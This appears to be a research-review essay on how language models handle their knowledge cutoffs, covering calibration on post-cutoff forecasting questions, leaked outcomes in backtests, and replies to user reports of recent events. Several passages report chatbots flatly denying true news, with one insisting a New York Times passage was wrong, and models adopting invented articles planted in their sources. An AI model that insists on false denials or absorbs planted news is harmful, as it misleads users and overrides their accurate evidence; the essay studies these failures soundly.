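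Llama-3.3-70B made the opposite error. Its accuracy fell to about chance after the second quarter of 2021, but it kept claiming knowledge until the first quarter of 2023, seven quarters later. When Qian and colleagues changed the threshold for deciding when knowledge and claims end, this gap stayed at six or seven quarters, but GPT-4o's grew from one quarter to six, so the GPT-4o result is much less certain.

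In the news test, Llama-3.3-70B's score dropped in February 2023 and again that September. Its knowledge of financial figures therefore seems to end well before its knowledge of news, but its claims about financial figures ended around the time of the first drop in news knowledge. The model may be applying a rough estimate of its overall cutoff to subjects in which its knowledge ends earlier. If so, even an accurate estimate wouldn't be enough for it to identify which recent facts it knows.

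### What year does the model think it is?

A model also needs today's date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measures in two ways which year a model treats as current. The first method uses verb tense. A model should predict "was" after "In 1960 there" and "will" after "In 2050 there". Its implied current year is the first year for which present and future verbs together are more likely than past ones. The second method is to ask the model what year it is.

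In 13 base models, the implied year differed from the end of the training data by an average of only 0.85 years. This makes sense because text written before an event doesn't usually describe it in the past tense. A model's stated year, by contrast, comes mostly from post-training. When van Adrichem and colleagues added a constant to every year in the post-training data of a small OLMo 2 model, its stated year moved by almost exactly the same amount.

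Telling a model the date corrects the year it states more reliably than the year its verb tense implies. After being trained with the current year in its instructions, the same small model was given each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250 as the current year. It stated the given year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tense implied that year only 1.7% of the time. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the larger models tested, always stated the right year, and its implied year matched 53% of the time. Most of these years are far from any date a real user would give, and verb tense isn't a measure of confidence. Still, a model that can repeat today's date may not use it when answering other questions.

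A model that gets the current date wrong can fail to account for the whole period since its cutoff. Suppose a model's knowledge ends in January 2026 and someone uses it in December 2026. If it answers as though the date were still January, it will treat the 2026 World Cup as a future event when it has already happened, and it will answer questions about current office-holders as if its information were up to date.

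The size of the resulting error depends on how quickly the facts change. In the earlier example about office-holders, a model's accuracy fell from 90% to 63% in two years while its confidence stayed at 90%. If offices change hands at a steady rate, its accuracy $m$ months after the cutoff is

$$0.9 \times 0.7^{m/24}.$$

A model that assumes no time has passed will therefore already be overconfident by 15 points after one year.

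To correct for this, the model needs its correct cutoff date as well as today's date. GPT-OSS-120B's measured boundary was September 2023, but the model gave its cutoff as September 2021. Told that the date was September 2025, it would calculate that its information was four years old instead of two. Using the same formula, it would lower its confidence to 44% when its accuracy was 63%, which is underconfident by 19 points.

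## How well calibrated are models about events after the cutoff?

A model without search has to forecast anything that happened after its cutoff, even last week's election result. Forecasting questions are therefore a natural test of post-cutoff calibration. These questions are written for prediction markets and forecasting tournaments, and have clear answers once the event is over.

These tests are easier for a model than ordinary conversation. They usually make it clear that the answer isn't known yet, so the model doesn't have to work out that the question goes beyond its knowledge. Most also ask yes-or-no questions, which a model can get right about half the time by guessing. A model that guesses with 80% confidence is overconfident by about 30 points on a yes-or-no question, but by about 77 points when picking the winner of a 32-team tournament.

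Models that rely on memory alone forecast only slightly better than simple averages and tend to be overconfident, though less so than some headline figures suggest. The best systems that search the news and combine several forecasts are now about as accurate as expert human forecasters.

### KalshiBench and the meaning of "confidence"

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, a set of questions from Kalshi, a US exchange where people trade on the outcomes of events. Nel tested five models on 300 questions that resolved in October and November 2025, after the models' cutoffs. Reported expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2, but the GPT-5.2 figure seems to be largely an artefact of how the prompt asked for confidence.

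The prompt told each model to answer "yes" or "no" and then give its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the answer was "yes", so a "no" should come with a number below 50. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave only one number below 50, so it was probably stating its confidence in whichever answer it had chosen. If it answered "no" with 95% confidence and the event didn't happen, its Brier score should be 0.0025 (lower is better), but the scoring would treat the answer as a 95% forecast of "yes" and give it 0.9025.

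Two of the paper's tables give conflicting figures for this reason. In one, GPT-5.2 is wrong in 28% of its answers above 90% confidence. The other labels the share of questions that resolved "yes" as "accuracy", and gives 34% for the same range, which would imply an error rate of 66%. Added up across all bins, the second table's figures give 121 questions, which is the number that resolved "yes", whereas GPT-5.2 answered 196 correctly.

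| Model | "No" answers | Numbers below 50 | Reported ECE | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.120 | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.284 | 73.7% | 64.3% |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.298 | 79.4% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 0.395 | 80.1% | 65.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.297 | 81.7% | 65.7% |

Claude mostly used the scale as the prompt asked, but the other three models seem to have mixed the two readings. The ECE ranking therefore partly reflects which models followed the instruction. The average confidence column is the same under either reading because it counts a 5 as 95% confidence in "no".

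By that measure, all five models were still overconfident, by 5 to 16 points. GPT-5.2's gap was 15 points, so its ECE was probably about 0.15. Nel also concludes that extended reasoning harms calibration, but the main evidence is GPT-5.2's inflated score, and the test didn't compare the same model with and without extended reasoning.

Overconfidence was worst at the highest confidence levels, where a rule for defending answers would apply. Of the answers given with more than 90% confidence, 15% to 32% were wrong, depending on the model.

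The same confusion probably affects *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026), which tested four models on 150 questions from 2025. It reports that GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitics questions right but had a Brier score of 0.40. These figures can't both be correct if the model's numbers were chances of "yes" that agreed with its answers. Each right answer would then have a squared error of at most 0.25 and each wrong one at most 1, so the score couldn't exceed $0.88 \times 0.25 + 0.12 \times 1 = 0.34$. This problem makes the paper's calibration figures unreliable but doesn't affect its accuracy figures.

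### Barely better than the base rate

In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) avoided the problem by asking only for a probability. They gave four Claude models and two Qwen models 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with no search or background information. They compared each model with the base rate, a constant forecast equal to the share of questions that resolved "yes".

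On the later half of the questions, the Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with about 0.216 for the base rate. The larger Qwen model scored 0.210, not significantly better than the base rate, and the smaller one scored 0.234, which was worse. Newer Claude models did no better than older ones.

The study counts every question resolved since 30 June 2025 as post-cutoff, but that date is too early for some models. Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated cutoff is January 2026, so about 490 of its 1,152 "post-cutoff" questions resolved before its cutoff. The problem affects only 51 of Claude Opus 4.6's 1,501 questions and none of Claude Opus 4.1's.

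A score close to the base rate doesn't imply poor calibration, because the base rate forecast is itself perfectly calibrated. The Brier score can separate the two issues, since it breaks down into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{calibration error} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

Calibration error is the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes within bins. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. Uncertainty depends only on how evenly outcomes split between "yes" and "no".

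| Claude Opus | Older questions | Post-cutoff questions |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Resolution | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |

Opus was better calibrated after the cutoff but worse at distinguishing events that happened from those that didn't. Its typical calibration gap (root mean square) fell from about 15 points to 11. The confidence intervals overlap, so the improvement may be due to chance, but there is no sign that calibration got worse. The four Claude models' errors also became more alike. Li, Li and Cong interpret this as a shared habit of hedging towards the base rate, which a calibrated model should do when it knows less.

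### The form of the question matters

In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on questions based on scientific advances, most of them from papers published between January 2024 and March 2026. Some questions gave four possible methods and asked which would achieve a certain result. On a subset of these, GPT-5.4 had an ECE of 0.040 and an accuracy of 85% for papers from before its cutoff, compared with 0.041 and 82% for later ones. DeepSeek R1 was much worse calibrated, and its ECE rose from 0.252 to 0.332.

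Other questions asked whether a result would appear by a certain date. All six models were close to chance on these, with ECEs between 0.16 and 0.31. GPT-5.4 was well calibrated on one type of question about future research, but not on these.

Wu and colleagues also found that models expected advances later than they happened, by a median of four months to more than two years. But the questions cover only advances that had happened by March 2026. Even a good forecaster would have given some chance to later dates, so its forecasts for these advances would look too late on average. This makes it hard to say how much of the delay is a real bias.

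Errors in a model's recall of past events may also affect its forecasts. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, asked four models about 1,300 resolved markets and 1,350 open ones. For each open market, they found the ten most similar resolved markets and checked whether the model had recalled their outcomes.

Forecast error was about 0.02 higher for each of the ten outcomes that the model misremembered, and about 0.007 higher for each one it couldn't recall, compared with outcomes it remembered with some wrong details. This suggests that false memories harm forecasts more than missing ones do. But the finding is only a correlation, and the researchers measured error against market prices because the markets were still open and had no outcomes yet.

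### Does calibration get worse with time?

Li, Li and Cong come closest to measuring change over time. They repeated their Opus analysis with buffers of up to 360 days around the cutoff, leaving out the questions that fell inside. If forecasts got steadily worse with time, the average score should have risen as the buffer widened, but it stayed between 0.180 and 0.195.

This is weak evidence about calibration. The Brier score also depends on resolution and uncertainty, so opposite changes in these components could cancel out. The researchers also acknowledge that they didn't break down their results by time since the cutoff.

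Even if forecasts stayed stable, models could still become more overconfident in conversation. A model can hedge when it treats a question as a forecast, however old its information is, but it won't if it answers as though no time has passed since its cutoff.

### How leaked outcomes flatter a backtest

Researchers often test forecasting on past events because waiting for new ones takes months. These tests measure forecasting only if the model has no access to the outcomes.

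*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. The models' average Brier score was 0.11 on events before all their cutoffs and 0.24 on events after them all. Human forecasters scored 0.232 and 0.243 on the same two sets, so the later questions were barely harder. Scores also worsened sharply at the models' own cutoffs. On questions from the last three months of 2024, GPT-5.1, whose data ended that September, scored 0.204, while DeepSeek-V3.2, which had a later cutoff, scored 0.136.

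Telling the models not to use information from after 2022 closed only 48% of the gap between the two sets. Gemini 2.5 Flash still gave a 100% chance that a new country would join NATO in 2023, with the explanation that Turkey and Hungary had already ratified the accession. Other models' written reasoning looked free of later information, but their forecasts were still too accurate.

Leaks can also make a model look less overconfident than it is. Suppose a model has seen the outcomes of 40% of the questions in a backtest and answers all of those correctly with 99% confidence. On the rest, it is 80% confident and 65% accurate. Overall, its average confidence is 88% and its accuracy is 79%, so it appears overconfident by 9 points, but the gap is 15 points on the questions whose outcomes it hadn't seen.

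Some past events leak more than others. The Claude models in the Polymarket study did no better on older questions, probably because many Polymarket questions concern minor events that the models never learned about or didn't retain. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, the gap that remained after the instruction was 0.111 for politics and geopolitics but only 0.010 for business.

Information in the prompt can also leak outcomes, as *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (Fezzi, 2026) showed in a November 2026 audit. Four models estimated the chance that each of 675 late-stage cancer trials would run to completion. When a trial stops early, the public registry lists its enrolment as the number of patients who had joined by then. A low number therefore hints at the outcome, even though enrolment looks like part of the trial's design.

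Removing enrolment didn't solve the problem, because the models could identify many of the trials. Given only the design, Claude Opus 5.5 produced the eight-digit registry number for 69% of the trials. It ranked completed trials above stopped ones with an AUROC of 0.899. Its AUROC was 0.722 on 136 other trials whose status became final after GPT-5.5's cutoff of December 2025, and the other three models scored between 0.57 and 0.65 on those trials.

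The drop doesn't show exactly how much the models had relied on memory, because the later trials were also different in kind. About two-thirds of the later trials ended before Claude's cutoff of June 2026. Claude led GPT-5.5 by only 0.01 on those trials, compared with 0.24 on the 43 that neither model could have seen. If memory explained the lead, it should have been larger on the trials that ended before Claude's cutoff. However, only nine of the 43 trials had stopped.

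Fezzi also found that all four models underestimated completion. Their average forecasts were between 66% and 71%, while 75% of the trials finished. However, this result comes from the 675 original trials, nearly all of which ended before Claude's cutoff. For the later trials, the audit reports only how well the models ranked them, so it can't show whether the models also underestimate completion when the outcomes weren't in their training data. False recall may explain part of the error, since between 30% and 53% of the trials that a model recalled as stopped had finished.

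DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered exactly 0 or 100 in 85% of the trials. Fezzi corrected its forecasts with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from stated confidence to actual results. This reduced the model's ECE from 0.219 to 0.024 and left its AUROC almost unchanged. Such a correction needs graded outcomes, which don't exist yet for the newest events.

### Have systems with search caught up with experts?

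ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced in July 2026 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models.

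The test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. The data therefore can't rule out equal accuracy, but they don't show it either. Cassi's system was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The benchmark's other questions are automatically generated and concern data series such as share prices. AI systems had matched superforecasters on those questions in May.

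The Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. It compares those predictions with newer systems' predictions on different questions using a statistical extrapolation, which becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer, but some of its objections are strong. The 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and made few updates, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts. The company also objects that some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, don't resemble the problems that decision-makers face.

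Its most important objection is that the systems may be copying market prices. On market questions, a system can see the current price, which is already a good forecast. An earlier analysis by the institute found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. A system that copies a well-calibrated market will also be well calibrated, but this is little evidence of how good its own judgement is.

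*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) compares several systems with a baseline that uses no language model, only the market price for market questions and historical averages for data series. The scores below use the Brier Index, $100 \times (1 - \sqrt{\text{Brier}})$, on which a constant forecast of 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100.

| Forecaster | Market questions | Data series | Overall |
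|---|---|---|---|
| Prices and averages only | 81.5 | 58.3 | 69.9 |
| Cassi | 82.0 | 59.6 | 70.8 |
| Murphy's system | 83.8 | 62.7 | 73.3 |

All the systems had access to the market prices, but none was significantly better than the prices alone on market questions. However, Murphy's system beat the baseline overall, mainly because of its forecasts for data series. The forecasts date from October and November 2025, so they don't settle whether the systems of July 2026 add more.

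Murphy also tested which parts of the system helped. Giving the model the market price improved forecasts substantially, and so did averaging several independent attempts. Recalibration made no clear difference for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In preliminary tests with another model, Kimi K2.5, recalibrating with Platt scaling added 1.48 points without the market price and 0.72 with it. Recalibration therefore seems to help most when the model isn't given a good outside forecast.

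Because this was also a backtest, Murphy filtered the search results to remove anything published after the forecast date. An audit still found later information in 1.5% of the remaining results. The share of affected forecasts could be much higher, since each forecast may draw on many results. If leaks were independent and each forecast used 20 results, 26% of forecasts would include at least one leak.

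Metaculus runs live tournaments, which avoid leaked outcomes. It hides the expert forecasts from the bots so that they can't copy them. In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus compared a team of the best bots with ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. The bots' average head-to-head score was −1.25, where zero means equal performance, and the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had scored −20.03.

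The bots nearly matched Metaculus's professional forecasters in the spring competition, but only when the bots' forecasts were combined, which an ordinary chat assistant doesn't do. Individually, nine of the ten professionals scored higher than every bot. Good Judgment's statement that the professionals have beaten the bots "by a large margin" in every quarterly competition is now out of date.

Neither ForecastBench nor Metaculus reports calibration separately from accuracy in these comparisons. The comparisons show that AI systems can produce good probabilities about future events, but not that an assistant's stated confidence is reliable when it answers from memory.

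### When search makes confidence worse

Giving a model news doesn't always improve its forecast. In one of Karkar and Chopra's examples, a model correctly predicted that US tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June 2025, but changed its answer to "yes" after reading headlines that such a rise was likely. In another, the question was whether applications to MATS, a research programme, would open in March, and news results led the model to answer about the Mid-America Trucking Show instead.

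If an event has already happened, a model with search can look up the outcome instead of forecasting it, but it still has to check the details. Wu and colleagues tested this with true claims about scientific results and false copies with one detail changed. The ECEs below are for GPT-5.4 on papers published after its cutoff.

| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 0.152 | 0.039 |
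| Altered claims | 0.211 | 0.527 |

With search, GPT-5.4 became much better calibrated on true claims and much worse on altered ones. In one case, the researchers altered a claim about metal catalysts by adding that the particles were smaller than 2 nanometres, and the model found the paper and confirmed the claim. Part of the change seems to come from the model answering "yes" more often in general, because calibration on altered claims also got worse, to 0.461, when the search covered only material from before the cutoff. A model that can search may therefore confirm a user's account of a recent event with high confidence when the account is nearly right but gets an important detail wrong.

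## What happens when a user reports an event the model has never heard of?

A model can also reject a user's accurate account of a recent event. On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas. Hours later, the magazine WIRED asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen," according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). Perplexity, a search engine that answers with a language model, rejected the question's premise and suggested that the user had seen misinformation. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot didn't make this mistake.

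The training data for WIRED's version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024, so it couldn't have included the raid. Perplexity's reply correctly described Maduro as president "as of late 2025", but information from late 2025 can't rule out an event in January 2026.

The philosopher Brian Earp (2026), in *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?*, describes a longer dispute with ChatGPT 5.2. He had read in the New York Times that María Corina Machado, the Venezuelan opposition leader, had won the Nobel Peace Prize, and he asked ChatGPT why. She won it in October 2025, after the model's cutoff. ChatGPT replied that she hadn't won it but had received the European Parliament's Sakharov Prize in 2024, which it said people often loosely call a "peace prize".

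Earp pasted in the passage from the New York Times. ChatGPT called it factually wrong, suggested that the newspaper had confused the two prizes, and recommended a correction. He then sent a screenshot of a source he had found on Google. By his account, the model kept denying the award as he pushed back. The denial was more persuasive because Machado had received the Sakharov Prize, so an honest user could have confused the two.

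### When a missing memory is evidence

These replies treat the lack of any record of an event as evidence that it didn't happen. This reasoning is often sound, but only when the model would probably recall the event if it had happened. For example, if a user says that the Eiffel Tower burned down in 2015, a model should be very confident that it didn't, because such a fire would have left a huge number of traces in the model's training data.

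Bayes' rule makes this exact. Let $H$ mean that the event happened and $M$ mean that the model has no memory of it. Then

$$\frac{\Pr(H \mid M)}{\Pr(\text{not } H \mid M)} = \frac{\Pr(H)}{\Pr(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{\Pr(M \mid H)}{\Pr(M \mid \text{not } H)}.$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Its denominator is about 1 if we ignore false memories. After the cutoff, its numerator is also about 1, since the model would have no memory of the event even if it happened. The ratio is then close to 1, so the missing memory should barely change the model's estimate.

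Suppose a model's cutoff is June 2025 and 80% of users' reports of the kinds below are true. The odds that a report is true are then 4 to 1, before accounting for the model's memory.

| Reported event | Chance of no memory if it happened | Likelihood ratio | Chance that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture of a president, January 2024 | 2% | 0.02 | 7% |
| Capture of a president, May 2025 | 50% | 0.5 | 67% |
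| Capture of a president, January 2026 | 100% | 1 | 80% |
| Resignation of a village mayor, January 2024 | 95% | 0.95 | 79% |

A model that denies the January 2026 capture is in effect using the ratio for January 2024, so it puts the chance that the event happened at 7% when it should be 80%. The same mistake is possible with rare facts from before the cutoff, such as the village mayor's resignation, because the model would probably have no memory of the resignation whether or not it happened.

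An estimate of 80% can be reasonable even for something as unusual as the capture of a president. Suppose the odds against it in a given week are 10,000 to 1. A user is far more likely to mention such a capture if it has just happened, because people rarely ask a chatbot about one otherwise. If the report is 40,000 times as likely when the event is real, the odds are 4 to 1 that it happened, or 80%. The factor would be much smaller for events people often make up, such as celebrity deaths, so a model can have good reasons to doubt a report other than not remembering the event.

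A misplaced cutoff doesn't fully explain Earp's exchange. Suppose ChatGPT had started with a 7% chance that Machado won the prize, and that a user is 100 times as likely to paste such a New York Times passage if she won than if she didn't. The passage should have raised the chance to about 88%. To stay below 50%, the model would have needed to start below 1% or give the passage far too little weight.

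The official cutoff date isn't always enough to get the ratio right. In a test by Qian and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B's financial knowledge ended ten quarters before its official cutoff. A model that relied on the official date would therefore wrongly count having no memory of a 2022 financial result as evidence against that result.

### Deciding when to search

ChatGPT and Perplexity can both search the web, so they don't need to rely on memory. On 5 January, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research centre that works with CJR, asked ChatGPT WIRED's question again. This time it searched and answered correctly. CJR argues that OpenAI probably hadn't retrained the model in two days, so the original fault lay in the decision about when to search rather than in the training cutoff.

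Searches cost money and slow down replies, so most chatbots use automated systems to decide which questions need a search. The companies don't disclose how these systems work. A Perplexity spokesperson told WIRED that the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which CJR takes to mean that the system devoted less computation to the answer.

The retest supports CJR's argument but doesn't settle the cause. Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after hearing from WIRED and thought OpenAI had already patched the problem. By 5 January there was also much more news to find. Still, other tests gave similarly inconsistent results. When Republic World (2026), an Indian news outlet, asked four chatbots about the raid, ChatGPT rejected the premise, but Perplexity, Gemini and Grok confirmed the capture. As late as April, *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026), a post on the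 personal blog In That Howling Infinite, reproduced a long conversation in which a chatbot still insisted that the capture hadn't happened.

A model that mistakes its lack of memory of an event for evidence that the event didn't happen may also fail to search for it. Suppose a chatbot searches only when it estimates more than a 10% chance that its answer is wrong. If it puts the chance of the capture at 7%, it will deny the capture without searching, but if it puts the chance at 80%, it will search. Treating surprising questions as likely fraud makes this worse, because important news is often surprising.

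Searching also makes a lack of reports informative again. If a search would find reports of a real raid 95% of the time, finding none reduces the odds that the raid happened from 4 to 1 in favour to 5 to 1 against, or a 17% chance. A lack of reports is weaker evidence in the first minutes after an event, before newspapers have covered it.

### Believing invented news

Some doubt about users' reports is reasonable. In June 2026, a Claude Opus model doubted a true report that SpaceX had merged with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, until it searched. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, defended the model, arguing that a model that accepts every report of recent news will also accept invented ones. The merger was surprising. According to the software company Mobisoft Infotech, it was the largest ever recorded and valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion.

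Researchers could measure this trade-off by giving models true and invented user reports of events after the cutoff and counting how many of each the models accept. Zhang and Stadie (2026) ran a similar test with news articles in *One Fabrication Is Enough*. They used 195 sets of five passages. Each set had one invented article and four genuine passages of recent news. They showed four models each passage separately, along with the date, and asked whether it was fabricated. The models couldn't search, and they knew none of the 20 events from 2026 that the researchers asked them about.

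| Model | Invented articles called fabricated | Genuine passages called fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 42% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 92% | 20% |
| All four | 98% | 46% |

If 950 of every 1,000 reports of recent news were true, a model with the average rates would reject about 434 true reports to catch 49 of the 50 invented ones. A model that accepted everything would make only 50 mistakes. That much scepticism would be worthwhile only if believing an invented report were at least about nine times as bad as rejecting a true one.

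When Zhang and Stadie told the models that exactly one of the five passages was fabricated, the models picked the right one 94% of the time. This suggests that the models were good at telling invented news from genuine news, at least on these articles, although Zhang and Stadie conclude that they can't. The main problem was that the models called far too many passages fabricated. Users' false reports may be harder to spot, since they are often only a sentence long and contain fewer clues than an article written by a language model.

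The models were far less sceptical when they had a different task. Zhang and Stadie asked three of the same models to forecast share prices with an invented article among their sources. In the simplest system, only 6% of the models' explanations expressed doubt about the invented event. Across five such systems, 82% of the forecasts that had contradicted the article changed to agree with it. When the researchers reran one of the systems without the article, 17% changed in that direction. A model may therefore reject a true event when asked whether it happened, but accept a false one in a document it is using for another task.

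Search doesn't always expose a fabrication either. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt two leading forecasting systems and added an invented article to the news archive the systems searched. The systems found the article in about 90% of runs. One system has a supervising model that reviews the other models' forecasts. In a related test, this supervisor flagged in 29% of runs that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. That is a good reason for doubt, because several outlets would usually report a real event of any importance. But the supervisor could replace the forecast only when it was highly confident, and it did so in 10 of 300 runs.

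General knowledge can help a model reject some false reports without any memory of the event. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) describes 240 false claims about events unfamiliar to GPT-4o-mini. In its explanations, the model attributed its verdicts on 122 of them to general knowledge, which is enough to reject a claim that the World Economic Forum implants microchips. It reported no reliable basis for a verdict on another 108. These explanations may not describe how the model reached its answers.

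Overall accuracy can hide differences in how a model treats true and false reports. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) reports that GPT-4o remained accurate on claims about post-cutoff events, although it gave a verdict on only 917 of the 1,970 claims. The filter for these claims looked for events after September 2021, two years before GPT-4o's cutoff, so the model may have known many of the answers.

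### Anthropic's instructions

Developers can tell a model how to handle such reports in its system prompt, the instructions they add at the start of every conversation. In November 2026, Anthropic's published system prompt for Claude Opus 5 stated that the model "neither confirms nor denies" claims about events after May 2026 that it can't verify without search. When asked about current events, Claude should give its most recent information, warn that this may be outdated, and recommend a web search.

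This rule would have prevented ChatGPT's flat denials, and it correctly treats a missing memory as uninformative. But it doesn't distinguish plausible reports from implausible ones, so taken literally, it requires the same response to news of a new prime minister as to news of a city on the Moon.

In its *system prompts* from October 2025, Anthropic instructed Claude Haiku 4.5 to neither agree with nor deny claims about events after January 2025. It instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search when a user mentions such an event, especially a death, election, appointment or major incident, and to avoid overconfident claims about what a search finds or fails to find.

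Sonnet's instructions more directly address the failure to search, but it is unclear whether current models have similar instructions. According to its *System prompts* page, Anthropic now publishes one version of the prompt for current models, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It doesn't publish the versions for chats with search turned on.

Anthropic sometimes puts news in the prompt. In October 2026, it told Claude Opus 5 that the company had suspended access to two newer models in June to comply with US export controls and restored it on 1 July. Anthropic also told Claude that the model knew about these events only from the notice, and instructed it not to deny the suspension. Such notices work only for events a developer thinks to include.

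An earlier prompt, for Claude 4.6, stated that Donald Trump was the current US president. The software developer Simon Willison writes that the model would otherwise have denied this, partly because it knew that Trump had falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic removed the statement for Claude 4.7, which has a later cutoff. As with Machado's Sakharov Prize, correct knowledge of an earlier event made a true report look like a familiar mistake.

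## Do users dispute unfamiliar questions more often than familiar ones?

If users mainly dispute answers about rare facts and recent events, where models are often weak, a model's average calibration score is a poor guide to how well calibrated it is on disputed answers.

The dispute rate is the share of answers that users doubt, contradict or reject in their next message. The hypothesis is that this rate is higher for rare and post-cutoff questions than for familiar ones. No published study seems to have made either comparison. The closest research sorts disputes by topic or by whether the assistant agreed with the user, but not by how rare or recent the subject was.

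Even if the rate is higher, most disputes could still be about familiar questions, because people may ask many more of them. If unfamiliar questions are a share $s$ of all questions, and users dispute them $r$ times as often as familiar ones, then their share of all disputes is

$$\frac{rs}{rs + 1 - s}.$$

If one question in ten is unfamiliar and users dispute the answers to those questions twice as often as other answers, unfamiliar questions account for only 18% of disputes. To make up the majority, their answers would have to be disputed more than nine times as often. If three questions in ten are unfamiliar, a little over twice as often would be enough.

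### Why the rate could be higher or lower

People often know things that weren't in a model's training data, such as how their workplace operates, which shops in their town have closed, or what was in this morning's news. They will quickly notice when a model gets these things wrong, which probably happens more often than with facts the training data covered well.

Some people ask about obscure subjects because they don't know the answer. Someone who asks where a minor composer was born usually can't tell whether the reply is right. People also dispute correct answers about well-known subjects. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes a user who asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and considered the correct replies propaganda.

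Suppose a model gets a share $a$ of its answers right, and users dispute a share $u$ of its right answers and $v$ of its wrong ones. The dispute rate is then $au + (1-a)v$. The invented numbers below illustrate how much this rate depends on what the user knows.

| Question | Answers that are right | Right answers disputed | Wrong answers disputed | Dispute rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 90% | 3% | 30% | 5.7% |
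| Rare, and the user knows the subject | 40% | 3% | 70% | 43.2% |
| Rare, and the user doesn't | 40% | 3% | 5% | 4.2% |

In this example, the model is wrong six times as often on rare questions as on familiar ones. Yet users who don't know the subject dispute its answers to rare questions less often than its answers to familiar ones.

Users seem to miss many mistakes. Eltigani, Bin Faisal and colleagues (2025), in *WaLLM*, ran a general-purpose chatbot on WhatsApp for 96 people recruited in Pakistan, Sudan and African communities in the United States. The users didn't challenge most of its inaccurate answers. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* found 12 replies that made factual claims in a sample of 50, and nine of those 12 contained at least one error. Users didn't always notice, and in two cases they chose the reply with the most mistakes.

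Whether someone checks an answer may depend more on the person than on the question. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne gave 199 people six factual questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. A chatbot gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones, and participants could check the answers elsewhere. Whether they did depended mainly on attitudes they already had, such as trust in chatbots. Some always checked and others never did. All six questions were fairly obscure, though, so the experiment couldn't show whether people check answers to familiar questions less often.

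### What real users did on WildChat

WildChat is a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, from people who got free access in exchange for sharing their chats with researchers. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) used WildChat to study replies in which the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed a view that the user had stated as their own. The user's next message counted as pushback if it doubted, disputed or rejected what the assistant had said, or insisted on the user's own position. A language model also judged whether the assistant's position was correct.

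| | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| All replies | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| Assistant right | 19.3% | 7.2% |
| Assistant wrong | 23.8% | 12.2% |

Users pushed back two and a half times as often when the assistant disagreed with them as when it did not. Whether the assistant was right mattered much less. When it disagreed, users pushed back 4.5 percentage points more often if it was wrong than if it was right, but this difference could be due to chance because the 95% confidence intervals overlap (17.8% to 29.7% when it was wrong, 16.2% to 22.5% when it was right).

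The difference was larger when another model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged correctness. Users pushed back on 14% of challenges when it judged the assistant right and 27% when it judged the assistant wrong. But these figures come from only 80 and 64 challenges, and the two judges agreed only moderately about which positions were correct.

These results suggest roughly how much a model's extra errors on rare questions could raise the dispute rate. Suppose a model gets 90% of familiar questions and 40% of rare ones right, and users dispute right and wrong answers at the rates Huang found after challenges, whatever the subject.

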